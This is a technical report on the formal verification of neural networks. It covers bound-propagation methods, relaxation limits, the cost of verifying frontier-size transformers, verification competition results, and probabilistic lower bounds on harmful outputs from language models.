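Clipping also makes it practical to update the limits of hidden neurons during branch and bound. Existing tools usually compute these limits only once, at the start, because recomputing all of them after every split is too slow. In one example from the Clip-and-Verify paper, a full recomputation takes 10 seconds per case, while updating the stored formulas for a smaller input box takes 0.3 seconds.

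On a benchmark of neural controllers, the more thorough version of clipping cut the number of cases from 142 million to 5.3 million. The time fell much less, from 115 to 84 seconds, because each case took more work. On another benchmark, the number of cases halved but the time rose by 80%. On the 200 image problems, adding clipping to BICCOS raised the number of proofs from 121 to 131 in a new set of runs.

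### Why precision falls with depth

Interval errors multiply from layer to layer. Applying the weights of the small network's first layer twice, without any ReLUs, turns (x1, x2) into (2·x1, 2·x2), so the true range doubles every two layers. The computed interval doubles every layer, so after 20 layers it is 1,024 times too wide. In general, Vorobyov and Ilyushin note, the computed width after k such layers grows like ρ^k, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix with its minus signs removed (2 in this example).

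CROWN would bound this chain of layers exactly, because it contains no ReLU to enclose. Salman and colleagues identify three sources of error in CROWN and related methods.

One source of lost precision is the unstable ReLU. Its upper line is furthest from the true value at z = 0, where the error is −u·l/(u − l). With limits l = −2 and u = 2, this error is 1, and with l = −4 and u = 4, it is 2.

The errors also compound. Loose limits in one layer produce looser lines, which produce looser limits in the next. Loose limits also make more ReLUs look unstable, and each of those adds more error.

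The third source is the loss of correlations between neurons in the same layer. CROWN draws each ReLU's lines from that neuron's own limits, as if every combination of values within the limits were possible. In the small network, the two ReLU inputs z1 and z2 always satisfy |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. The possible pairs form a diamond with half the area of the square that the limits describe. The diamond excludes the square's corners, including (2, 2), which produces the loose bound of 4.

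In an experiment by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, loose bounds on hidden neurons made the output bounds much looser in deeper networks. They had to use interval propagation for some hidden neurons to divide CROWN's work between two GPUs. With two layers of 256 neurons, the output bounds barely changed, but they shifted by about 4 to 6 with four layers and by 750 to 790 with six. All of these bounds were still sound, but bounds that loose are unlikely to prove anything.

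### The convex relaxation barrier

Better lines can only help so much. If v is the output of an unstable ReLU with input z, the tightest convex shape around its graph is a triangle:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

CROWN uses the upper side of the triangle and replaces the two lower sides with one line, while a linear program can use the full triangle for every ReLU at once. Salman and colleagues proved that no method that relaxes each layer separately in this way can do better than this linear program, and they called the limit the convex relaxation barrier. For the small network the limit is 3, reached at the point (1, 0), where the triangles allow both ReLUs to return 1.5. CROWN's upper bound was already 3, so no other choice of lines would have improved it.

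To find out how much the barrier matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved these linear programs exactly for a range of image classifiers, which took more than 22 years of processor time. One was an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. An exact solver, given an hour per image, showed that the share of test images on which an attacker could cause errors by changing each pixel by up to a tenth of its range was between 16% and 34%. A fast relaxation could only guarantee that this share was at most 71%. The best possible relaxation of this kind lowered that bound to 62%, still nearly twice the solver's upper figure. The gap was much smaller for a network with certified training (14% from the solver against 17% from the relaxation), so how much the barrier matters depends heavily on the training method.

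The barrier has a way round it. The triangle describes a ReLU as a function of the single number z, but z is itself a combination of several inputs with limits of their own. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) takes those inputs into account and gets a tighter relaxation while still considering one neuron at a time. In the small network, x1 is at most 1, so

ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2 and ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2.

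Adding the two inequalities gives y ≤ 2, the exact maximum, without any splits. In the 2020 experiments, a fast algorithm built on such inequalities outperformed the strongest possible method subject to the barrier.

### Relaxing several neurons together

Multi-neuron relaxations bound groups of ReLUs jointly, which recovers some of the lost correlations. For the small network, a single joint inequality is enough. The two ReLU outputs always sum to at most x1 + 1, and therefore to at most 2.

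Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, asked whether such relaxations could remove the barrier. They start from a 2024 result by Baader and colleagues, who showed that the triangle relaxation cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers. For example, the network x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) has a true maximum of 1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, and interval propagation, which is looser, gives 2. A multi-neuron relaxation gives exactly 1.

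For other networks, even the strongest multi-neuron relaxation fails. In one of Mao and colleagues' examples, the first layer can produce the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never their midpoint, (1, 1). Any convex set that contains the first two pairs must also contain the midpoint. The later layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1| from each pair (u1, u2). The true minimum is 1, but the formula gives 0 at the impossible pair (1, 1), so the relaxation cannot prove any lower bound above 0. Scaling up the output weights can make this error arbitrarily large.

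Relaxing several layers jointly doesn't solve the problem unless the relaxation covers the whole network. For any fixed share of the layers short of all of them, Mao and colleagues construct networks for which the relaxation's error is arbitrarily large, by inserting layers that do nothing between the two halves of the example. They call this limit the universal convex barrier and have checked the proofs in Lean. No fixed relaxation of this kind can therefore be a complete verifier without something extra, such as branch and bound.

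Within branch and bound, the strongest layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation never needs more cases than a single-neuron one in the worst case, and it sometimes needs exponentially fewer. But it takes a lot of computation. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) therefore compute joint bounds for only a few neurons, chosen by the same rules that verifiers use to decide which ReLU to split. With this method, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more problems than its basic version on fully connected classifiers of handwritten digits.

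### "Unknown" or exponential time

Interval propagation and CROWN run in polynomial time, but they sometimes return "unknown". Branch and bound resolves those cases but brings back the exponential search. Tighter relaxations let that search stop earlier on many networks without changing the worst case. In practice, a tool also has a time limit and returns "unknown" when it runs out.

The number of cases is already large for small control problems. One Clip-and-Verify test was to prove that a neural controller keeps a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor drone stable over a wide range of states. α,β-CROWN had not finished after three days without clipping, but with clipping the proof took about 22 hours and 1.1 billion cases.

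### Sampling the limits instead of proving them

Marzari and colleagues try to avoid this choice with PT-LiRPA, a method that gives a weaker guarantee. It runs the network on randomly chosen inputs from the set X, records the lowest and highest value each neuron receives, and uses those values as l and u in CROWN or a similar method. Because the sampled range always lies inside the true range, the enclosing lines are tighter and fewer ReLUs count as unstable.

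A result from statistics determines how many samples are necessary. For a single neuron, the sampled range is correct for at least a fraction R of the inputs, with probability ψ, if the number of samples is at least

ln(1 − ψ)/ln(R).

With both set to 99%, 459 samples are enough. To give the same guarantee for all neurons of a 1,000-neuron network at once, the corresponding formula requires about 1.15 million samples per neuron. Marzari and colleagues therefore add a second result, from extreme value statistics, that bounds how far the true extremes are likely to lie beyond the sampled ones.

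In tests, PT-LiRPA certified input changes up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case methods could, with at least 99% confidence. It also gave answers on competition problems that formal verifiers had left open. It would hardly help with the small network, though, because sampling tightens the limits on each neuron but does not restore the correlations between neurons. The limits of −2 and 2 in that network are already exact, so the sampled bound would end up close to 3.

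The method gives up soundness because it counts a ReLU that stayed off in every sample as stable, even if some rare input would switch it on. A "proved" result then covers only most inputs in X, and only with high probability. That may be good enough for random disturbances such as sensor noise, but an attacker can search for the rare inputs that the samples missed.

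## What would these methods cost on a frontier-size language model?

CROWN runs in polynomial time, but even one pass on a frontier-size model would be an enormous calculation. The estimate below is a rough calculation made for this report, not a published figure. It assumes a dense transformer, which uses all its weights for every token, with 100 layers and a 1,000-token prompt. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The model represents each token as 16,384 numbers (the model's width), and each feed-forward block has 65,536 neurons. The set X is a small region around one prompt, in which the numbers representing the tokens can vary slightly.

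1. A layer has about 12 × 16,384² = 3.2 billion weights, so the model has about 322 billion.
2. Running the model once takes one multiplication and one addition per weight and token. That is about 6.4 × 10^14 operations.
3. Every token has its own value for every neuron, so there are 65,536 × 1,000 × 100 = 6.6 billion feed-forward values to bound.
4. For each of them, CROWN works backwards through the layers below, which is half the network on average. It does so twice, for the upper and the lower limit. The cost is about the same as running the whole model once.
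5. The total is 6.6 × 10^9 × 6.4 × 10^14, or roughly 4 × 10^24 operations.

Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). Bounding the neurons for a single prompt would therefore take at least 4% as many operations as training one of those models.

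| Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|
| Running the model once on 1,000 tokens | 6 × 10^14 |
| Interval propagation | 1–3 × 10^15 |
| One CROWN pass | 4 × 10^24 |
| Training most 2026 Claude models | under 10^26 |

This estimate is accurate only to about an order of magnitude. The number of operations would be about half as large if each token attends only to earlier tokens, and could be about four times as large if the method also bounds the quantities inside the attention blocks. Prompt length matters much more, because a longer prompt increases both the number of values to bound and the computation needed to bound each one. A prompt of 100,000 tokens would take at least 4 × 10^28 operations, or more than 400 of those training runs.

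### Cheap bounds and expensive searches

Interval propagation would avoid nearly all of this computation. It needs two to four matrix multiplications for each one in the model, so it takes about as much compute as running the model a few times. But its bounds would be too loose to be useful. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, tested it on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. (A head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer.) Each head's input token vectors could vary by 0.1% to 2% of their length. The interval bound typically overshot the worst output by 6 to 19 times the entire range over which the output could move. This was the error for a single head, before any further layers could widen it.

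CROWN did much better on the same heads, though not always well enough. With variations of 0.2% and the query (the token doing the reading) held fixed, it overshot by 2% of the output's range. With variations of 1% in every token including the query, it overshot by 217%.

Optimising CROWN's slopes multiplies the computation by at least the number of gradient steps, so 20 steps would raise the estimate to about 10^26 operations. The optimisation may not help much either. On GPT-2's heads, Ataei found that the comparison between α-CROWN and a tighter method barely changed between 20 and 500 steps.

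Branching adds further passes. If a verifier computes the limits once and reuses them in every case, each case needs only one backward pass from the output, or about 6 × 10^14 operations. A budget of 10^26 operations would then cover about 1.6 × 10^11 cases, roughly the number produced by splitting 37 neurons in every combination. The model has 6.6 billion neurons, so even if only one in a million were unstable, there would be 6,600 unstable neurons.

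Tight bounds let solvers skip most of this search on small networks, but such bounds are unlikely to be available for a frontier-size model. A large AI company could afford the arithmetic of a single CROWN pass for a few prompts. But the pass would probably return "unknown", and the worst-case cost of the search needed to resolve that would be beyond the company's budget.

### Splitting the work between GPUs

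Memory is another constraint, because standard verifiers keep the network's weights and CROWN's coefficient matrices on a single GPU. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from the training of large models to spread this data over two GPUs.

With tensor parallelism, each GPU holds half of every weight matrix and does half of the calculation. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, this cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. But the bounds were looser in deeper networks, shifting by about 750 with six layers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin accepted the looser bounds because computing the hidden neurons' limits with CROWN would have made the GPUs exchange data at every step.

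The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the storage. Each GPU keeps half of every weight matrix, fetches the other half just before using it, and deletes it afterwards. The calculation itself doesn't change, so the bounds were identical to the last bit. The saving was smaller, at 34–39% of peak memory on wide networks, because every GPU still holds the full coefficient matrices. For d layers of width h on P GPUs, Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate the peak as

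h² · (d/P + 1 + C),

where C is the number of coefficient matrices in memory at once. Adding GPUs shrinks only the first term.

In the hypothetical transformer, the other terms would dominate. Bounding all the neurons in one feed-forward block requires a coefficient for every pair of one of 65.5 million neuron values and one of 16.4 million inputs. At four bytes each, they take up about 4 petabytes, more than 3,000 times the size of the model's weights. A verifier would have to process the neurons in small batches and go through the weights again for each batch.

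During branch and bound, memory fills with adjustable slopes rather than weights, because α-CROWN stores a slope for every neuron in every open case. One of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's test networks has 1.5 megabytes of weights, but with thousands of cases open at once, its slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes. Dividing the weights between GPUs saved no memory here, and the communication added about 4 megabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes. For the hypothetical transformer, one slope per feed-forward neuron would take 26 gigabytes per case, so 50 open cases would need as much memory as the weights.

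All these experiments used two GPUs. The software also does not yet handle transformers well. To run a vision transformer with about 75,000 parameters, Vorobyov and Ilyushin had to fix three incompatibilities in the verification library, which was written for data of a fixed shape.

### Products of two uncertain numbers

A ReLU network multiplies uncertain numbers only by fixed weights, so each product is linear in the uncertain number. In attention, both numbers in a product can be uncertain. Each token has a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers computed from its current representation. The model multiplies one token's query by another token's key, number by number, and adds up the results to get a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The attention head then averages the values using these weights, which again multiplies uncertain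 numbers by each other.

To bound a product xy with linear formulas, verifiers enclose it between planes. If x lies between lx and ux, and y between ly and uy, two upper bounds are

xy ≤ uy·x + lx·y − lx·uy

xy ≤ ly·x + ux·y − ux·ly

When both numbers lie between −1 and 1, these become xy ≤ x − y + 1 and xy ≤ y − x + 1. At (0, 0) the product is 0, but both planes allow values up to 1. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average error of such a plane equals half the width of x's range times half the width of y's. Doubling both ranges therefore quadruples the error, whereas doubling a ReLU's input range only doubles the error of its upper line.

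Both planes have the same average error, but each is tighter in different places. An earlier verifier always used the same one. Huang and colleagues blend the two, using gradient descent to find the blend that best proves the property, much as α-CROWN does with slopes. On small sentiment classifiers, their method proved robustness over larger regions than the earlier verifier in more than 85% of cases. The radius typically grew by less than 10%, while the time per query on a three-layer model rose from at most 21 seconds to as much as 100. On one dataset, the average radius they could certify fell from 0.32 with one attention layer to 0.14 with three. Looser bounds, more fragile networks or both could explain that drop. They did not try larger pre-trained models, citing the limits of current techniques and of their GPUs.

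Taking whichever plane is lower at each point gives a tighter bound. For x and y between −1 and 1, that bound is xy ≤ 1 − |x − y|, which is exact at all four corners. But it has a kink, and keeping both planes for every product would make the number of combinations grow exponentially. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) expresses the kink as a ReLU, since the smaller of a and b equals a − ReLU(a − b). The verifier can then enclose the ReLU with the usual lines and optimise them. This method was more precise on most of the paper's 1,400 test problems, but slower. It also adds the imprecision of an unstable ReLU to every product in attention.

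### Softmax and layer normalisation

Softmax gives token j the weight e^(s_j) divided by the sum of e^s over all the scores s. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) notes that exponentials and divisions cannot be written exactly in linear arithmetic, so the exact solvers for ReLU networks do not apply to softmax. The same is true of layer normalisation, which rescales each token's numbers to a standard mean and spread.

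A verifier that knows only a range for each score can still compute exact bounds on the softmax-weighted average. Take two tokens with values 0 and 1, and scores each between −1 and 1. The weighted average is largest when the token with value 1 has a score of 1 and the other has −1, which gives e/(e + 1/e), or about 0.88. With K tokens, the worst case always puts each score at one end of its range, which leaves 2^K combinations. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) proves that the verifier needs to check only K + 1 of them if it first sorts the tokens by value.

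Their method helped a lot on some easy tasks. It raised the share of images certified at one noise level from 20% to 78% for a small attention model that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. But on synthetic attention problems, the share it could prove fell from 18% with 4 tokens to 5% with 8, under 1% with 16, and zero with 32 or more. The softmax step was exact in all of these tests, so the remaining looseness came from elsewhere, including the loss of correlations between scores.

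Ataei traces the difficulty of verifying transformers to the product of query and key, whereas Rezazadeh and Davoodi say softmax attention is why transformers remain harder to verify than other networks. If the query is fixed, an algorithm can find a head's exact worst case in polynomial time, which took a median of 0.13 seconds on GPT-2. If the query can vary too, the problem is NP-hard even for a single head with only two tokens, when each of their numbers has its own range. Ataei's results seem more informative here because they separate the effect of the softmax from that of the query-key product. However, the query can rarely be fixed in a full model. Huang and colleagues point out that changing one token changes every position from the second attention layer onwards (or every later position, if tokens attend only to earlier ones).

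Ataei also developed a tighter bound that jointly treats all the tokens a head reads. When every token could vary by 1%, CROWN's error was typically 22 times as large as the joint bound's. But the joint bound took a median of 22 seconds for five tokens and 382 seconds for thirteen, while CROWN took at most a few hundredths of a second. The joint bound's central matrix has about 2,500 rows for thirteen tokens and would have 193,001 for a thousand. A sparser version would grow only in proportion to the number of tokens, but Ataei has not measured how much accuracy it loses.

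Layer normalisation shows why bounding one operation at a time works badly in wide models. To measure the spread of a token's numbers, the model averages their squared distances from the mean. Suppose the token can move a total distance of ρ in any direction. Nearly all of that movement could go into any one number, but not into all of them at once. A verifier that bounds each square separately allows nearly the full distance for every number. In GPT-2 small, whose width is 768, this makes the estimate of the squared-movement term 767 times too large. At a width of 16,384, it would be 16,383 times too large.

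Such errors add up over a block. Ataei calculated how much CROWN should overestimate the part of a GPT-2 block's response that a linear approximation misses, and the median was a factor of 140. In the tests with the smallest variations, CROWN's actual bounds were 1.26 to 2.34 times the predicted size.

### Text as input and output

So far, the set X has been a region of real numbers around the representation of a prompt. Most points in it do not correspond to any text. A small region may contain no other token, and then the proof covers no actual change of wording. But a region large enough to include synonyms may be too large for useful bounds.

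The alternative is to verify the model on the prompts themselves, which are discrete. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 prompts of ten tokens and 10^5000 of a thousand. A verifier that can only send prompts and read answers must try all of them in the worst case, since any prompt it skips could produce a forbidden answer. A verifier with access to the weights can reason about many prompts at once, but it then faces all the difficulties of bounding a transformer. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that verification is practical only for sets of prompts whose structure the verifier can exploit.

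For small sets, running the model on every prompt can be the better method. Suppose that 12 words in the 1,000-token prompt each have five possible synonyms. That makes 6^12, or about 2.2 billion, versions. Testing all of them would take about a third as much compute as the CROWN pass estimated above, and it would give a definite answer about the next token for every version. With 13 such words, testing would take about twice as much compute as the CROWN pass.

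Longer answers create another problem, because a language model adds each token it produces to its own input. The final softmax gives every possible next token a probability above zero, at least in exact arithmetic. A model that samples without restrictions can therefore produce any text, so the property "never writes this sentence" is false for every sentence. A useful specification must instead limit the probability of the sentence or restrict how the model chooses tokens.

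Always choosing the most probable token removes the randomness. But a slight change in the input can swap the top two candidates, and the model then continues from a different text. A verifier has to follow every token that could be the most probable for some input in X. If there are two candidates at each step, a 100-token answer has about 10^30 possible versions. When the model also uses tools or talks to people, the verifier has to bound their responses too, because they become part of the input.

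### Real numbers and rounded numbers

The gap between proofs that assume exact arithmetic and hardware that rounds also affects transformer verifiers. For example, Rezazadeh and Davoodi state their soundness theorem for exact arithmetic but ran their main experiments in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

Rounding in the verifier can produce a false proof. In a preliminary run of Ataei's method, the solver's upper bound was below a value that the problem allowed in 230 of 60,154 cases. The errors were at most 0.00066, but even an error that small makes the bound invalid. Ataei fixed this by computing a slightly higher bound that remains valid even when the solver's answer is inexact, with an explicit allowance for rounding. On GPT-2, this typically loosened the bound by only about 0.0000002, so the verifier's own rounding seems manageable.

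Rounding in the model is harder to handle, since the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In single precision, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's experiments, fully sharded data parallelism kept the order of operations and reproduced the original bounds exactly. Tensor parallelism split the sums between GPUs, which changed the bounds by a few hundred-millionths even on two-layer networks, where it otherwise lost no precision. A proof about a deployed model would have to cover every order of addition that the hardware might use.

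Language models also often run in formats much coarser than single precision. One common 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps eight significant binary digits, so rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%. Ataei's bounds on GPT-2's heads began to lose accuracy at variations larger than about that size. Actual rounding errors are usually smaller and partly cancel out, but a worst-case proof must also cover errors that are this large and add up.

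## What are the largest networks verified so far, and what was proved about them?

The largest network in VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Ladner and colleagues report that at the 2026 competition, the tool α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties posed about VGG-16. Three other tools proved 15 or 16. A year earlier, α,β-CROWN had proved 17 and found a counterexample to the other.

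Each of these proofs covers a single photograph and guarantees that VGG-16 gives it the same label whatever values the chosen pixels take within set limits. Some of the properties let one value change, and others let all 150,528 change (224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each). Ladner and colleagues do not break the 18 down by number of pixels, although a proof about one value is usually far easier than a proof about all of them.

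### How the competition works

The organisers run every tool themselves on rented Amazon servers of equal cost. Most participants choose a machine with one GPU and 24 gigabytes of GPU memory. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each problem, and the limits for one benchmark are meant to total at most six hours. In 2026 the limits were 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu property, 100 seconds for each photograph in several image benchmarks, and about 20 minutes for each VGG-16 property. The records therefore show what one GPU can do in minutes, and a well-funded team could spend much longer on each problem.

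The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and the others score proportionally less. The 18 problems about VGG-16 therefore count as much as the 1,080 problems about a small sentence classifier. A benchmark enters the main track if at least half of the participants vote for it.

In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 main benchmarks and nine additional ones. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9 out of 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2. α,β-CROWN had won every year since 2021, according to Zhou and colleagues. It won again in 2026 with 2,344.0 out of 2,400, while Vibecheck scored 2,278.6.

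### The results

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results from 2026, except those for the vision transformers, which are from 2025. A property counts as decided if the tool proves it or finds a counterexample. All the proofs are meant to be sound, apart from bugs and rounding errors.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Proved | Violated | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Same label when one or more pixel values change | 18 | 0 | 100% |
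| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | Image matches the requested distance to a vehicle | 8 | 12 | 95% |
| Lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | Output stays above or below a threshold | 20 | 12 | 100% |
| Database and video-streaming networks | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | Bounded error, or larger output for larger input | 194 | 0 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Local robustness | 127 | 33 | 80% |
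| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Local robustness | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | Local robustness | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Vision transformers (2025) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Local robustness | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ten collision-avoidance rules | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | Same label for variants of a sentence | 418 | 662 | 100% |
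| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | Stability over a region of states | 68 | 12 | 100% |

A decided property may be proved or disproved, so a high share of decided properties can include few proofs or none. The tools decided 36 properties of the traffic-sign classifiers, whose weights are mostly limited to 1 and −1, and all 36 were false.

The percentages are also not comparable from row to row, because the people who propose each benchmark choose its difficulty. For the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks, α,β-CROWN's developers first removed the photographs that CROWN or a similar method could verify without branching, so their tool would decide a larger share of randomly chosen photographs. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, shows how much the more elaborate methods add. It looks for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without branching. It decided 1,551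 problems on the main track, about half as many as α,β-CROWN.

The ACAS Xu row shows that verification has become much faster since 2017 on the same networks. Reluplex needed hours for some of the properties and timed out on others, while three tools in 2026 decided all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds each.

VNN-COMP covers only submitted networks, so the largest network verified there may not be the largest verified anywhere. Networks that researchers build or rewrite to make verification easier, such as the image classifier LipNeXt, can be much larger than VGG-16.

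### Why parameter count misleads

The largest lattice network has about 20 times as many parameters as the CIFAR-100 networks, but it is much easier to verify because it has only two inputs. Many of its parameters are also zero, because the benchmark's author combined several separate calculations into one ordinary network to suit the tools. Five tools decided all 32 lattice properties. One of them, SobolBox, is unsound, so its "proved" results were not proofs, although they were correct here. On the CIFAR-100 networks, which have 3,072 inputs, α,β-CROWN left 40 of 200 properties undecided.

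The number of inputs can also be misleading, because the range over which they can vary is what matters. In one benchmark, networks recognise objects in a room from images with 5,376 values, and α,β-CROWN decided 99 of the 100 properties. But those properties only require the label to stay the same when the camera moves or turns by a tiny amount, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

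The drone controller is at the other extreme, with 275 parameters. Its properties cover ring-shaped regions of the drone's possible states instead of a small neighbourhood around one state. PyRAT, the third-placed tool, proved 15 of the 18 properties of VGG-16 but none of the controller's 68 true properties. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the controller's true properties, and they proved all 68.

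Unstable neurons matter even when the function stays exactly the same. A program called ReluSplitter takes a network and produces an equivalent one that is harder to verify, by making stable neurons unstable. One way to do this uses the fact that

ReLU(z) = ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2

for every z that is at least zero. If z always lies between 1 and 3, the ReLU on the left is stable, but both ReLUs on the right are unstable. The output hasn't changed, yet a verifier now has two more neurons that it may have to split. In 2025 α,β-CROWN decided 171 of 220 problems in the ReluSplitter benchmark. In 2026 it decided all 120 in a new selection, while PyRAT decided 94.

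Training has a large effect as well. Ladner and colleagues report tests of α,β-CROWN on image classifiers with certified training, using 10,000 test photographs per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. The following four networks classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, which has ten categories:

| Network | Allowed change per value | Correct label | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
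|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Surprisingly, the verifier timed out less often with the larger change. Each network was trained to withstand the change in its own row, and training for a larger change probably leaves fewer unstable neurons. More of the properties are probably false, too, and a counterexample can be quick to find. The training also reduces accuracy, and these networks mislabel more than 40% of unaltered photographs.

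With the smaller change, the wide network looks less robust than the standard one, but this may only be because the verifier timed out on it more often. If every timed-out property were true, the wide network would be ahead, 74.6% to 72.6%. Across all six networks tested, the verifier timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 properties, and those runs took about 35 days of computing.

The image generators show why the exact wording of a property matters. Each network in that benchmark joins two parts. The first is meant to draw a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and the second estimates the distance from the scene. A proof shows that the estimate stays close to the requested distance, but it cannot show that the picture contains a vehicle at that distance, because the second part could be wrong.

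### When a "proved" result is wrong

The SoundnessBench benchmark tests the verifiers themselves. Its developers train networks with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss, so they know certain properties are false. According to Kaulen and colleagues, all the properties in the 2025 version were false. CORA still reported 18 of them as proved, and NeuralSAT reported 12. The 2026 version mixed true and false properties, and α,β-CROWN's only faulty result on the main track occurred there.

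Rounding caused a bigger dispute over the CIFAR-100 benchmark in 2025. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, reported 190 of the 200 properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN reported 100 as proved and gave counterexamples for 29. But a network can give slightly different outputs for the same input on different hardware, and a few of the counterexamples were so borderline that they no longer violated the property when the organisers reran them. With no tolerance for these differences, NNV lost no points and came first on the benchmark with 1,900. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong and its score fell to −1,140.

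For larger networks, NNV can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and that method probably produced the 190 results. A reader of the strict ranking alone would conclude that NNV was far ahead on networks of this size.

The organisers changed the rule for 2026, and a counterexample's input must now satisfy the specification exactly. If its output misses the boundary by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets full points, but a tool that reported a proof is not penalised for contradicting it. Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn points in such cases.

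### Why the transformers are so small

The vision transformers in the competition have up to 76,000 parameters. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, is about 37 million times as large. The α,β-CROWN team designed the benchmark in 2023 to encourage work on transformers, and had to simplify the networks considerably to give verifiers a chance:

- One network has two layers and the other has three, with three attention heads per layer.
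- A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats them much as a language model treats tokens. One network cuts each photograph into four patches and the other into 16, so attention has very few items to relate to each other.
- Batch normalisation replaces layer normalisation. Batch normalisation uses fixed averages once training has finished, so it is just a linear formula.
- Both networks had adversarial training, and one also had a small amount of certified training.

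The resulting networks are poor classifiers. They label about 60% and 62% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly.

α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 properties in 2025, PyRAT proved 83 and NeuralSAT 67. The allowed change was 1/255 per value. Before the competition, the benchmark's designers had attacked each photograph from 1,000 starting points and removed those for which they found a counterexample. So most of the 75 undecided properties are probably true, and the verifier failed to prove them in 100 seconds.

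Some of the image generators also use a transformer design, but with only five inputs. A transformer therefore does not have to be small to be verified. Verification is difficult when a network combines attention with thousands of inputs that can all change.

### Sentence classifiers

The competition comes closest to language with a benchmark called SafeNLP. Its two classifiers have one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs each. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. The benchmark's authors create each property in four steps:

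1. They take a sentence and produce variants with the same meaning, by changing letters and words or by having a language model rephrase it.
2. A larger language model, Sentence-BERT, turns every variant into a list of numbers, which for this benchmark has 30 entries.
3. They draw the smallest box that contains all of these lists.
4. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

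α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 properties, of which 418 were true. A counterexample here is a point in the box, and it may not correspond to any sentence at all. A proof has gaps as well. It doesn't cover a new rephrasing whose numbers fall outside the box, and it leaves out Sentence-BERT, which does most of the work of understanding the sentence. Only the 4,000-parameter classifier at the end has been verified.

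NeuralSAT's developers have since turned to GPT-type models in *ZonoGPT*, a preprint from September 2026.

### Lower bounds for real language models

Rigorous statements about full-size language models are possible if they concern one prompt and allow for chance. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute a number that the probability of a harmful answer cannot fall below. Their method treats all possible answers as a tree that branches at every token:

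1. Start with an empty answer, which has probability 1.
2. Pick an unfinished answer and run the model to get the probability of each possible next token. Multiply these by the probability of the answer so far.
3. If a judge, such as a word list or a classifier, labels one of the extended answers harmful, add its probability to a running total and stop extending it.
4. Repeat until the computing budget runs out. The total is the lower bound.

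Suppose a model begins its answer with "Sure" with probability 0.001, and the next token then makes the answer harmful with probability 0.5. From this branch alone, the probability of a harmful answer is at least 0.0005, because unexplored branches can only raise the total.

To find harmful branches quickly, the search compares the model's internal activations with those from 64 harmful and 64 harmless sample answers. It prioritizes branches that resemble the harmful ones. If this guidance is poor, the bound will be low but still valid.

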